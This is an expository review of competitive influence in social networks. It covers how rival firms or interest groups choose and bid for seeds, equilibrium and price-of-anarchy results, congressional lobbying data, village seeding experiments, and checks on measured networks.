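In Carnes and colleagues' simulations, a follower could win most of the market against an unsuspecting competitor with a larger budget. Ansari and colleagues found that the follower lost on three of four datasets, even though it knew all the leader's seeds and had equally many. Their leader chose seeds with a strong algorithm designed for a single marketer, and the follower responded with a near-greedy selection. In a Blotto contest, a follower that could see the leader's allocation could outbid it almost everywhere. In Carnes and colleagues' model, the follower can't take someone the leader has already recruited, so a leader that chooses well leaves it with weaker seeds.

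Ansari and colleagues argue that if both firms choose at the same time, they will probably use similar algorithms and want the same people. The researchers therefore combine recruiting with the spending problem. The firms first draw up a shortlist of influential people, then bid for each person in whole units of budget, as with discounts of 10% or 15%. The highest bidder gets the person as a seed, and a cascade follows.

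This is a Blotto contest whose prizes have no fixed values. To solve it, Ansari and colleagues use the *double oracle* method, which starts with a few allocations for each firm and finds an equilibrium among them. The method then adds each firm's best reply from the full list of allocations, solves the enlarged game, and repeats until neither firm has a better reply. A competitor facing a cascade could use the same approach, although each step requires estimating the spread from many sets of seeds.

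### When a rival's success helps

Greedy recruitment can fail if people remember earlier recommendations. Suppose Carla gives half her attention to Dan and half to Eve, and her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Firm A recruits Dan. If Eve never adopts anything, Carla adopts A's product with probability 1/2.

Now suppose firm B recruits a friend of Eve's, whom Eve is certain to copy. Half the time, Dan still persuades Carla before Eve adopts. The other half, Eve's adoption pushes Carla over her threshold, and Carla chooses between her friends' products at random. B's recruit therefore raises A's chance of winning Carla from 1/2 to 3/4.

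Borodin, Filmus and Oren (2010), in *Threshold models for competitive influence in social networks*, found that the greedy approach cannot be used in several natural competitive threshold models. For a broad family of models, they proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a result better than roughly the square root of the best one. If the best seeds would win 10,000 people, a guarantee on that scale covers only about 100. This limit applies to the worst case. They also proposed a natural model in which greedy recruitment works.

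Whether recruiting is tractable can therefore depend on whether someone who has turned down a firm's product may still buy it after hearing about a rival's. A map of friendships doesn't show this.

### Contests with no stable choice of seeds

Two firms may have no stable pair of targets, even without chance or thresholds. This can happen in a game introduced in *A Note on Competitive Diffusion Through Social Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010), where each firm recruits one person. At each step, people who haven't adopted look at their contacts who have. If those contacts all have the same product, they adopt it too. If the contacts have different products, they drop out and pass nothing on. A person recruited by both firms also drops out.

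Firms with equal budgets can get very unequal results. On the five-person star, one equilibrium has firm A recruiting the hub and firm B a leaf, which gives A four people and B one. B can't improve on this, because if it also chose the hub, the hub would drop out and neither firm would get anyone.

Alon and colleagues originally stated that a pure equilibrium, in which no firm randomises, exists whenever no two people are more than two ties apart. Takehara, Hachimori and Shigeno found a counterexample with two firms and, according to *Multi-Player Diffusion Games on Graph Classes* (2014), nine people. In their *Erratum*, Alon and colleagues accepted the counterexample and traced the mistake to a claim that everyone who adopts must be a seed or a direct contact of one.

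A five-person network shows the problem with that claim. Zoe is friends with Ana, Ben, Yan and Xi, so nobody is more than two ties from anyone else. Yan is also friends with Ana and Xi. If A recruits Ana and B recruits Ben, Zoe hears about both products at once and drops out. Yan adopts A's product from Ana, and Xi then adopts it from Yan, although Xi is not friends with Ana or Ben. Xi is also two ties from Ben, but that route runs through Zoe, who has dropped out.

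The corrected theorem for two firms requires that, after any one person and that person's contacts are removed, everyone left is within two ties of everyone else. Sufficiently dense random networks very probably meet this condition, but real social networks have structure that random ones lack.

Alon and colleagues' example with a maximum distance of three has 156 people, in three tight groups of 50 and six hubs that link them. If both firms recruit in the same group, the other 48 members drop out, leaving 108 people. One firm then has fewer than 60, and it could win at least 60 by recruiting a suitable hub instead. Every other pair of choices also gives at least one firm a reason to switch, so the firms have to randomise whom they recruit.

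With two firms, a pure equilibrium always exists on a *tree*, a connected network with no loops of friends. With more firms, a tree may have no pure equilibrium, although stars and networks in which everyone knows everyone have one for any number of firms. For general networks, *Complexity of Equilibrium in Diffusion Games on Social Networks* (2014) shows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard. It also gives an example in which a firm's payoff isn't submodular, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to this game.

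### Whether people adopt and which product they choose

Goyal and Kearns (2011), in *Competitive Contagion in Networks*, split each person's decision into two parts. If a fraction x of someone's contacts have adopted A's product and a fraction y have adopted B's, the *switching function* f gives the chance f(x + y) that this person adopts anything. The *selection function* g then gives the chance g(x/(x + y)) that an adopter picks A. Their main examples are

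f(z) = zʳ and g(u) = uˢ / (uˢ + (1 − u)ˢ).

If r is at most 1, each additional contact who adopts raises the chance of adoption no more than the one before. If r is above 1, the first few contacts to adopt have little effect. If s is 1, people choose a product in proportion to its share among the contacts who have adopted. If s is above 1, they choose the most common product among those contacts more often than in proportion to its share.

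Goyal and Kearns suggest that television sets fit diminishing returns, because a set is useful even if no friend owns one. Social networking services fit r and s above 1, because nobody wants to join alone and people tend to follow the majority of their friends.

The shape of f determines whether firms benefit from each other's presence. With s = 1, A's chance of winning a person is x · f(x + y)/(x + y). If f has diminishing returns, f(z)/z falls or stays level as z grows, so B's adopters can't help A, but they can if f has increasing returns. The table is for a person with a fifth of their contacts having adopted A.

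| Switching function | A's chance if B has no contacts | A's chance if B has another fifth |
|---|---|---|
| √z | 45% | 32% |
| z | 20% | 20% |
| z² | 4% | 8% |

### How many adoptions competition can lose

The *price of anarchy* here is the highest combined number of adopters the two firms could achieve, divided by their combined number at the worst equilibrium. Goyal and Kearns prove that this ratio is at most 4 on every network if returns diminish and s = 1.

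The proof uses two facts. With diminishing returns, a firm gets at least as many adopters alone as it does from the same seeds with a rival present. Also, a rival's seeds never lower the combined total. Let T be the largest combined total the firms could achieve. By the first fact, at least one firm would win T/2 or more adopters alone with its seeds from the plan that achieves T. Suppose this firm is A, and A considers switching to those seeds from an equilibrium.

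After the switch, the combined total would be at least T/2, so one of the firms would have at least T/4. If A does, it must already have at least T/4 at the equilibrium, or it would switch. If B does, its seeds alone would also win at least T/4, and adding A's equilibrium seeds can't lower the total. The equilibrium total is therefore at least T/4 in both cases.

Without diminishing returns, the firms can get stuck recruiting in a group where they win fewer customers than they could elsewhere. In one of Goyal and Kearns's examples, the audience is split into separate groups of 10 and 100 people, and everyone in a group listens to its two influential members. Each firm can recruit one person. Suppose people adopt less than one time in 25 when only one of those two members has adopted. Both firms may then recruit in the small group and get five customers each, because a firm that moved to the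 large group alone would expect fewer than five. Together they could have won all 100 people in the large group instead of 10, so the price of anarchy is 10.

Even slightly increasing returns can have a large effect over many steps. Suppose people are arranged in layers, everyone listens to the whole layer before theirs, and r = 1.1. If the two firms together recruit the entire first layer, everyone adopts. If only one firm recruits in this network, and it recruits half the first layer, about 47% of the second layer adopts but only 1.4% of the twentieth. With two such networks, both firms can therefore stay in one even when its last layer is about a thirty-fifth the size of the other's. Adding layers can make the possible loss arbitrarily large.

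In these examples, the firms could also settle on the better network in equilibrium. But Goyal, Heidari and Kearns (2014), in a later version of *Competitive Contagion in Networks*, show that with slightly increasing returns, even the best equilibrium can waste almost all the possible adoptions. Helping firms coordinate would then not be enough.

In *Price of Anarchy for the N-Player Competitive Cascade Game*, He and Kempe (2013) lowered the bound from 4 to 2 and extended it to any number of firms. They showed that diminishing returns in each person's decision make the total number of adopters submodular. If a firm at an equilibrium switched to its part of the best plan, it would get at least what its new seeds add to the total. By submodularity, these additions, summed over all firms, are at least the gap between the best total and the equilibrium total. Since no firm gains by switching,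 the equilibrium total is at least as large as that gap, so the best total is at most twice the equilibrium total.

The bound also covers equilibria in which firms randomise or coordinate through a shared signal. An example shows that it can't be lower. Four firms each give away one free sample in a network made up of the five-person star and four isolated people, and anyone with a contact who has adopted also adopts. If the other three firms choose the hub, a firm expects 1.25 customers from choosing it too and at most one from choosing anyone else. All four therefore choose the hub and share five customers. They could have won eight by giving one sample to the hub and the other three to isolated people, so the price of anarchy is 1.6. With N firms, N leaves and N isolated people, it is 2N/(N + 1), which approaches 2 as N grows.

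He and Kempe leave open whether a similar bound holds without submodularity. For games in which rivals still can't help each other, the older method gives a bound of only 2N. They also report that Tzoumas, Amanatidis and Markakis, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of a Competitive Diffusion Process over Social Networks*, found no upper limit in a threshold model without randomness.

These bounds cover the worst possible network, and the loss on a particular network may be much smaller. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) calculates the price of anarchy for a given network with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Its network determines which decision-makers have information about one another, not who influences whom within an audience. A similar calculation for an influence graph would be more useful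 to competitors and regulators than the general bound of 2.

### How a network can magnify a budget advantage

Goyal and Kearns also measure how much a richer firm's advantage can grow. To find the *budget multiplier*, they divide the ratio of the firms' final numbers of adopters by the ratio of their budgets, at the equilibrium where the result is largest. If the richer firm has three times its rival's budget and ends up with six times as many adopters at that equilibrium, the multiplier is 2.

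With diminishing returns and s = 1, the multiplier is at most 2 if the firms don't randomise, because the poorer firm can always imitate the richer one. Suppose the poorer firm has one seed and its rival has three. It can target the most productive of the rival's three seeds and win that person half the time. This gives it at least a sixth of the adopters the richer firm would get alone, so it must get at least that many at an equilibrium. The richer firm can therefore have at most six times as many adopters as the poorer one, which is twice its three-to-one advantage in seeds.

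If two firms in the earlier Blotto contest only have to keep to their budgets on average, the same ratio is 2 − b, where b is the poorer firm's budget divided by the richer firm's. The ratio is therefore also never above 2.

That limit disappears if people favour the local majority even slightly. In a layered network with s = 1.1, if one firm has three of the four people in the first layer and its rival has the fourth, the rival's share falls from 25% to 5.5% after ten more layers and to 0.06% after twenty. The poorer firm may then prefer to recruit in a much smaller group that the richer firm ignores. This can be an equilibrium, and adding layers can make the richer firm's advantage arbitrarily large.

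### Two different measures of waste

Masucci and Silva contrast their own result on waste with Bharathi and colleagues' bound of 2. They define the *price of competition* as the total cost to two competitors divided by the cost to a monopolist. In their model, any customer accepts the higher offer, however small. Two cooperating campaigns could therefore win the whole audience for a tiny sum ε, while two rivals spend their full budgets of B. Masucci and Silva put the ratio at B/ε, which has no upper limit as ε shrinks. (Counting both budgets would double it.)

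The bound of 2 concerns how many people adopt, so the results don't conflict. Both measures can be applied to the same contest.

| | Two firms with $1,000 each on the star, voter model | Four firms with one free sample each, star plus four isolated people |
|---|---|---|
| Most adopters possible, divided by adopters at equilibrium | 1 | 1.6 |
| Spending at equilibrium, divided by the least that would win the same people | No upper limit | 4 |

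In the voter model contest, all five people end up with one firm or the other whatever the firms spend, so competition doesn't reduce the number of adoptions. In the free-sample contest, giving one sample to the hub would have won the same five people as the four samples did. As the number of firms in that example grows, the spending ratio rises without limit, while the adoption ratio stays below 2.

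The spending result depends heavily on customers being willing to try a product in return for almost no money. If each of the five customers needed at least $5 to try any product, a monopolist would have to spend $25, and the ratio for two firms with $1,000 each would be 80. The model also fixes the budgets and gives firms no other use for the money. When firms choose their budgets, as in Bimpikis and colleagues' advertising model, the overspending is finite.

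The spending ratio measures how much competitors could save together by agreeing to spend less. It isn't a reason for a single competitor to cut its budget, because a firm that cuts alone loses customers. A firm also can't use either ratio to decide whom to recruit.

The money the firms lose isn't necessarily wasted, because customers receive it if the firms bid with discounts. The adoption ratio matters to people who would have benefited from a product but never got one. He and Kempe note that their total assumes adopters benefit. If the contest spreads something harmful, such as a false rumour, fewer adoptions are better.

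Goyal and Kearns interpret the price of anarchy as the improvement merging the firms could bring. For a regulator, the bound of 2 means a merger could at most double the number of adopters in a market with diminishing returns and proportional choice. The bound does not account for the higher prices a merged firm might charge.

A social media platform could achieve some of the same improvement without a merger by choosing the seeds for all its advertisers. In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Competitive Influence in Networks*, Borodin, Braverman and colleagues (2012) study how to do this so that no advertiser gains by misreporting what it wants.

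## Testing the method against real networks

To test whether real competitors spend by network value, a researcher needs to know who influences whom and what the rivals spent on each person. The US Congress comes close to providing both, because interest groups disclose their campaign contributions and legislators influence one another's votes.

*Influencing Connected Legislators* (Battaglini and Patacchini, 2018) models two interest groups with equal budgets that promise each legislator a payment for voting their way. Legislators want the money, with diminishing returns, and like to vote as their contacts do. They may also care whether the bill passes, but one vote among hundreds so rarely decides the outcome that this hardly affects the payments. The groups don't know legislators' exact preferences, so a slightly higher offer makes a vote only slightly more likely, and neither group has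 to randomise its offers.

If the value of money to legislators is logarithmic, each group's offer to a legislator is proportional to that legislator's *Katz-Bonacich centrality*. This has the same formula as Bimpikis and colleagues' absorption centrality, with α replaced by φ, which measures how strongly legislators respond to their contacts. Katz-Bonacich centrality is therefore proportional to a network value averaged over target times.

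### What the contributions show

Battaglini and Patacchini used data on contributions from political action committees to members of the House of Representatives in five Congresses, from 2005 to 2015. The average member received about $922,000. Two members had a tie if they had graduated from the same school or university within eight years of each other. Contributions can't have created these ties, which mostly date from long before the members entered politics.

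The ties predict behaviour, but weakly. Among pairs of members with the same party, gender and state, those with a tie were 4 percentage points more likely to have cosponsored a bill by the other member. They also voted alike 1.2 percentage points more often, whereas belonging to the same party added 43 points.

Members with higher centrality received more money, about $16,000 for each standard deviation, which is less than 2% of the average. The paper compares this to the benefit of belonging to the majority party, but its table puts that benefit at about $114,000. The number of ties had no significant effect.

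The estimate of φ was only 0.035. If all of a member's contacts became 10 percentage points more likely to support a bill, the member would become about a third of a point more likely to support it. On the star without self-loops, a φ of 0.035 would make the hub worth 13% more than a leaf, compared with more than two and a half times as much in the earlier example with α = 1/2.

When φ is this small, centrality depends almost entirely on one step of influence. It may have predicted contributions better than the number of ties did because it gives more weight to being one of a colleague's two contacts than to being one of twenty. But Battaglini and Patacchini chose φ to fit the contributions, an advantage the competing measures didn't have.

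Several things weaken a causal reading. About 64% of the members had no measured tie. Former classmates may also know the same wealthy donors, which would bring them money even if they never influenced each other's votes. The analysis controls for differences between schools with at least five alumni in Congress, but not for differences between year groups at the same school.

The estimate of φ also depends on how the network is built. In one check, Battaglini and Patacchini counted shared schools without making each member's weights sum to 1, and the estimate rose to 0.50. At that value, four members who were all tied to one another and to nobody else would have negative centrality, so the check is hard to interpret.

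The data combine contributions from all the committees, so they also can't show whether rivals matched each other's spending. In the model, the effect of one group's money doesn't depend on what the others give, so a group with no rival would also allocate its money by centrality. The results are therefore evidence that more money goes to more influential people, but not that competitors reach an equilibrium.

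In *Effectiveness of Connected Legislators*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2020) later studied what legislators achieve rather than what they receive. They found that every measure of centrality in the cosponsor network seemed to predict effectiveness. After they used alumni ties to correct for how legislators choose cosponsors, only the measure from their model still predicted it.

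Comparable tests of rivals' spending in elections and advertising are scarce. Vohra (2025), in *Strategic Influencers and the Shaping of Beliefs*, points out that the usual evidence for targeting central people comes from settings with a single sponsor. Vohra's model also suggests that a test would need data on what people already believe. A single sponsor gains most from central people who lean the other way, since supporters already hear friendly messages. When there is a rival, spending on supporters also crowds out the rival's messages, and if this effect is strong enough, both sides concentrate on their own supporters. A study that ignored people's leanings could therefore mistake the effect of those leanings for the effect of network position.

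### Field experiments with one sponsor

Field experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, because researchers randomly assign each village a method for choosing its first recipients. But the experiments below have one sponsor and no rival, so they test whom to inform but not how to divide a budget in a contest.

In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2018), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues asked villagers in India who would be good at spreading news. In each of 213 villages in Karnataka, the researchers told three or five households about a promotion in which anyone who phoned a free number would win cash or a mobile phone. Villages averaged 11.7 calls when the researchers told the nominated "gossips", 8.1 when they told random households and 6.9 when they told respected elders.

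The second trial covered 521 villages in Haryana, where six people per village spread reminders about vaccination for a year. About 23 children attended the average monthly vaccination camp in villages with nominated gossips, compared with 18 in villages with randomly chosen messengers. That is 27% more, although the paper's summary gives 22%.

The nominees tended to be central, but their centrality explained only part of their advantage. Villagers may also have known who was talkative or persuasive, which a network map doesn't show.

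*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) tested network position more directly in 200 villages in Malawi. In each village, government advisers trained two farmers in pit planting, a way of growing maize that keeps more water around the plants. The advisers chose the farmers in a quarter of the villages. In the others, the researchers chose them using simulations of how the practice might spread. The table shows the results after three years in the 141 villages with data.

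| How the two farmers were chosen | Average centrality of each | Villages where anyone else adopted | Adoption among other farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By advisers | 0.21 and 0.13 | 54% | 7.5% |
| Both central | 0.28 and 0.19 | 85% | 11% |
| One central, one usually not | 0.27 and 0.07 | 73% | 8% |
| By location of homes | 0.15 and 0.10 | 73% | 9% |

Training two central farmers made it much more likely that the practice spread at all. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, as could those between the three methods the researchers used. Centrality alone can't explain the results, because the farmers chosen by location were less central than those the advisers chose, yet the practice spread in more of their villages.

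### When one contact is not enough

Beaman and colleagues suggest that many farmers needed to hear about pit planting from more than one person. They compared farmers who knew one or both of the trained farmers with farmers in other villages who knew people the same method would have picked. In the first year, knowing both trained farmers made someone 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting, while knowing only one made almost no difference. In the second year, knowing both raised adoption by 3.9 points and knowing one raised it by 1.2, but the difference could be due to chance.

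Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, found stronger evidence in a country-wide marketing experiment. They randomly varied whether they encouraged one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data. The results didn't fit the independent cascade model, in which each friend has a separate chance of persuading someone.

If people need to hear from two sources, a person's value depends on whether someone with the same contacts is also spreading the message. In Beaman and colleagues' example of eight connected farmers, training a random pair has a 40% chance of informing nobody else, and even the best pair informs only three of the other six. If one source is enough, 70% of pairs inform everyone within two periods. A competitor promoting an unfamiliar practice should evaluate people as groups rather than add up their individual network values.

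Targeting the best-connected people can also work badly when they have most of the ties, because their contacts then have few ties to one another and can't reinforce the message. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, found this pattern in a health trial with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. They expect the pattern to be strongest for behaviour that needs a lot of reinforcement. They note that earlier trials gave mixed results on whether targeting well-connected people works better than choosing at random.

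### Would a few more random targets do as well?

Mapping a network is expensive. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, cite an estimate of $190,000 and more than eight months for surveys in 120 Indian villages. They ask how many extra people a sponsor would have to recruit at random to match the best choice of seeds.

Suppose a star network has a hub connected to 1,000 leaves, and everyone who hears a message has a 50% chance of passing it to each contact. Telling the hub reaches about 500 people. Telling six random leaves reaches almost as many, because there is a 98% chance that at least one tells the hub. In simulations on real village networks in India, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones.

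The published version, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), limits the claim to independent cascades. In that model, either a few extra random seeds beat the best targeting, or even the best targeting doesn't spread the message far. Beaman and colleagues write that the argument holds only if people adopt after a single exposure, talk often, and have enough time. According to the 2018 version, random seeding does poorly if people need several contacts to be persuaded.

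The argument doesn't apply when the rival recruits the hub. If adoption is permanent, a firm that recruits six leaves of the large star keeps only those six, because they can reach everyone else only through the hub. The rival gets the hub and about 497 leaves.

It also fails in the voter model, where the hub copies only one person at a time, so a few leaves have little effect on it. In the long run, the hub of this star is worth about 500 leaves. Recruiting people at random also differs from randomising bids in a Blotto contest, where average spending still follows network value.

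A competitor can measure the value of a map in dollars of budget instead of extra seeds. In the earlier contest on the five-person star, ignoring influence hurt a firm with $1,000 as much as losing $43 of its budget against a rival playing its equilibrium strategy, or $231 against a rival who exploited the mistake. Those amounts are the most a map would be worth to the firm for a single contest against each rival.

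Grouping people by type may be easier than mapping the full network. In *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, Sadler (2025) estimates how many new adopters a seed of each type would produce, then recruits from the type with the highest estimate. This method needs much less detailed data than a full map, but it assumes that one contact is enough to persuade someone.

### How people play Blotto in the laboratory

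Laboratory experiments can test how people divide a budget against a rival, without the difficulty of measuring influence. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2013), Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta gave players unequal budgets and found the patterns that theory predicts under two rules for awarding prizes. When the higher bid won each prize, poorer players gave up some prizes unpredictably, while richer players bid varying amounts on all of them. When each player's chance of winning a prize equalled their share of the spending on it, both richer and poorer players tended to divide their budgets evenly.

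*Multi-dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) describes a tournament in which play looked less like equilibrium. Each participant divided 120 troops among six battlefields once, and that allocation was matched against every other participant's. Participants seemed to think about a few simple features, such as how many battlefields to concentrate on and whether to assign just over a round number of troops. A competitor who expects these habits can exploit them, but may become predictable too.

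The prizes in these experiments don't influence one another, so the results support the theory of how people divide a budget once they know the values, but not the calculation of the values.

### How measured networks mislead

Friends often choose alike because they have similar tastes, and an analyst can mistake this for influence. In the opening example, each friend had a one-in-four chance of copying Ana. If each friend's first choice were a coin toss, each would end up agreeing with her 62.5% of the time. Similar tastes could produce the same agreement without any copying, and Ana would then be worth one unit instead of two.

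A firm that made this mistake would bid up to $800 for Ana from a budget of $1,000, when it should bid no more than $400. Against a rival with the same budget playing the equilibrium strategy, it would win 45% of the total value instead of half. A rival who knew about the mistake could hold it to a third of the value. The firm can detect the mistake by making offers to randomly chosen people and checking whether their friends' choices change.

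Surveys also miss ties. Beaman and colleagues reached more than 80% of households in every village and counted a tie if either person named the other, but many studies have much less complete data. If a survey misses one of the four ties on the five-person star, the hub's long-run value appears to be 1.6 instead of 1.92, and the leaf whose tie is missing appears to be worth 1 instead of 0.77.

People may trust different contacts on different subjects. Beaman and colleagues therefore asked farmers whom they consulted about farming, and left out friends with whom the farmers only shared food. Suppose the leaves of the star copy the hub half the time when they choose a phone but only one time in ten when they choose insurance. After one step, the hub is worth 2.2 in the phone market but only 0.6 in the insurance market, where each leaf is worth 1.1. An insurer that relied on the phone network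 would rank the hub first, although the hub is the least valuable person in its own market.

### Checking whether a plan survives

Before spending money, a competitor can check how much its plan depends on uncertain measurements.

1. Compute the network values and bids from the best available estimates.
2. Remove a random tenth of the ties and recompute the values. Repeat this several hundred times. Survey gaps are rarely random, so also try removing all the ties that particular people reported and adding plausible missing ones.
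3. Halve and double the weights of the self-loops.
4. Try earlier and later target times.
5. Remove all influence, in case the apparent influence is only similarity.
6. For each version, see whether the ranking changes and how much the original plan would lose if that version were true.

The table shows the results of this check for the five-person star. A firm bids according to the long-run values, with 38.5% on the hub and 15.4% on each leaf, but one of the other versions is true. Its rival has the same budget and knows the true values. If the firm knew them too, it would win half the total value. The losses show how far it falls short of that half, in percentage points of the total value.

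| What is actually true | Hub's share | Each leaf's share | Loss against an equilibrium rival | Loss against a rival who also knows the firm's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tie to the hub doesn't exist | 32% | 16% (20% for the leaf without the tie) | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Self-loops have half the weight | 43% | 14% | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Self-loops have double the weight | 33% | 17% | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| The contest ends after one step | 44% | 14% | 0.2 | 4.5 |
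| Nobody influences anyone | 20% | 20% | 4.4 | 15.0 |

The hub ranks first in every version except the last, and the plan loses little against an equilibrium rival as long as people influence one another. In this example, the firm should therefore test whether any influence exists before it pays for a more detailed map.

The losses can be larger on other networks. In the earlier example of two groups of 50 people, half the value eventually moved from one group to the other through a single friendship, and none would have moved without it. A competitor should check such ties individually, because removing ties at random will usually leave them in place. It should also look for versions of the network in which one person holds at least half the value, because the best plan against an equally funded rival is then to spend the whole budget on that person.
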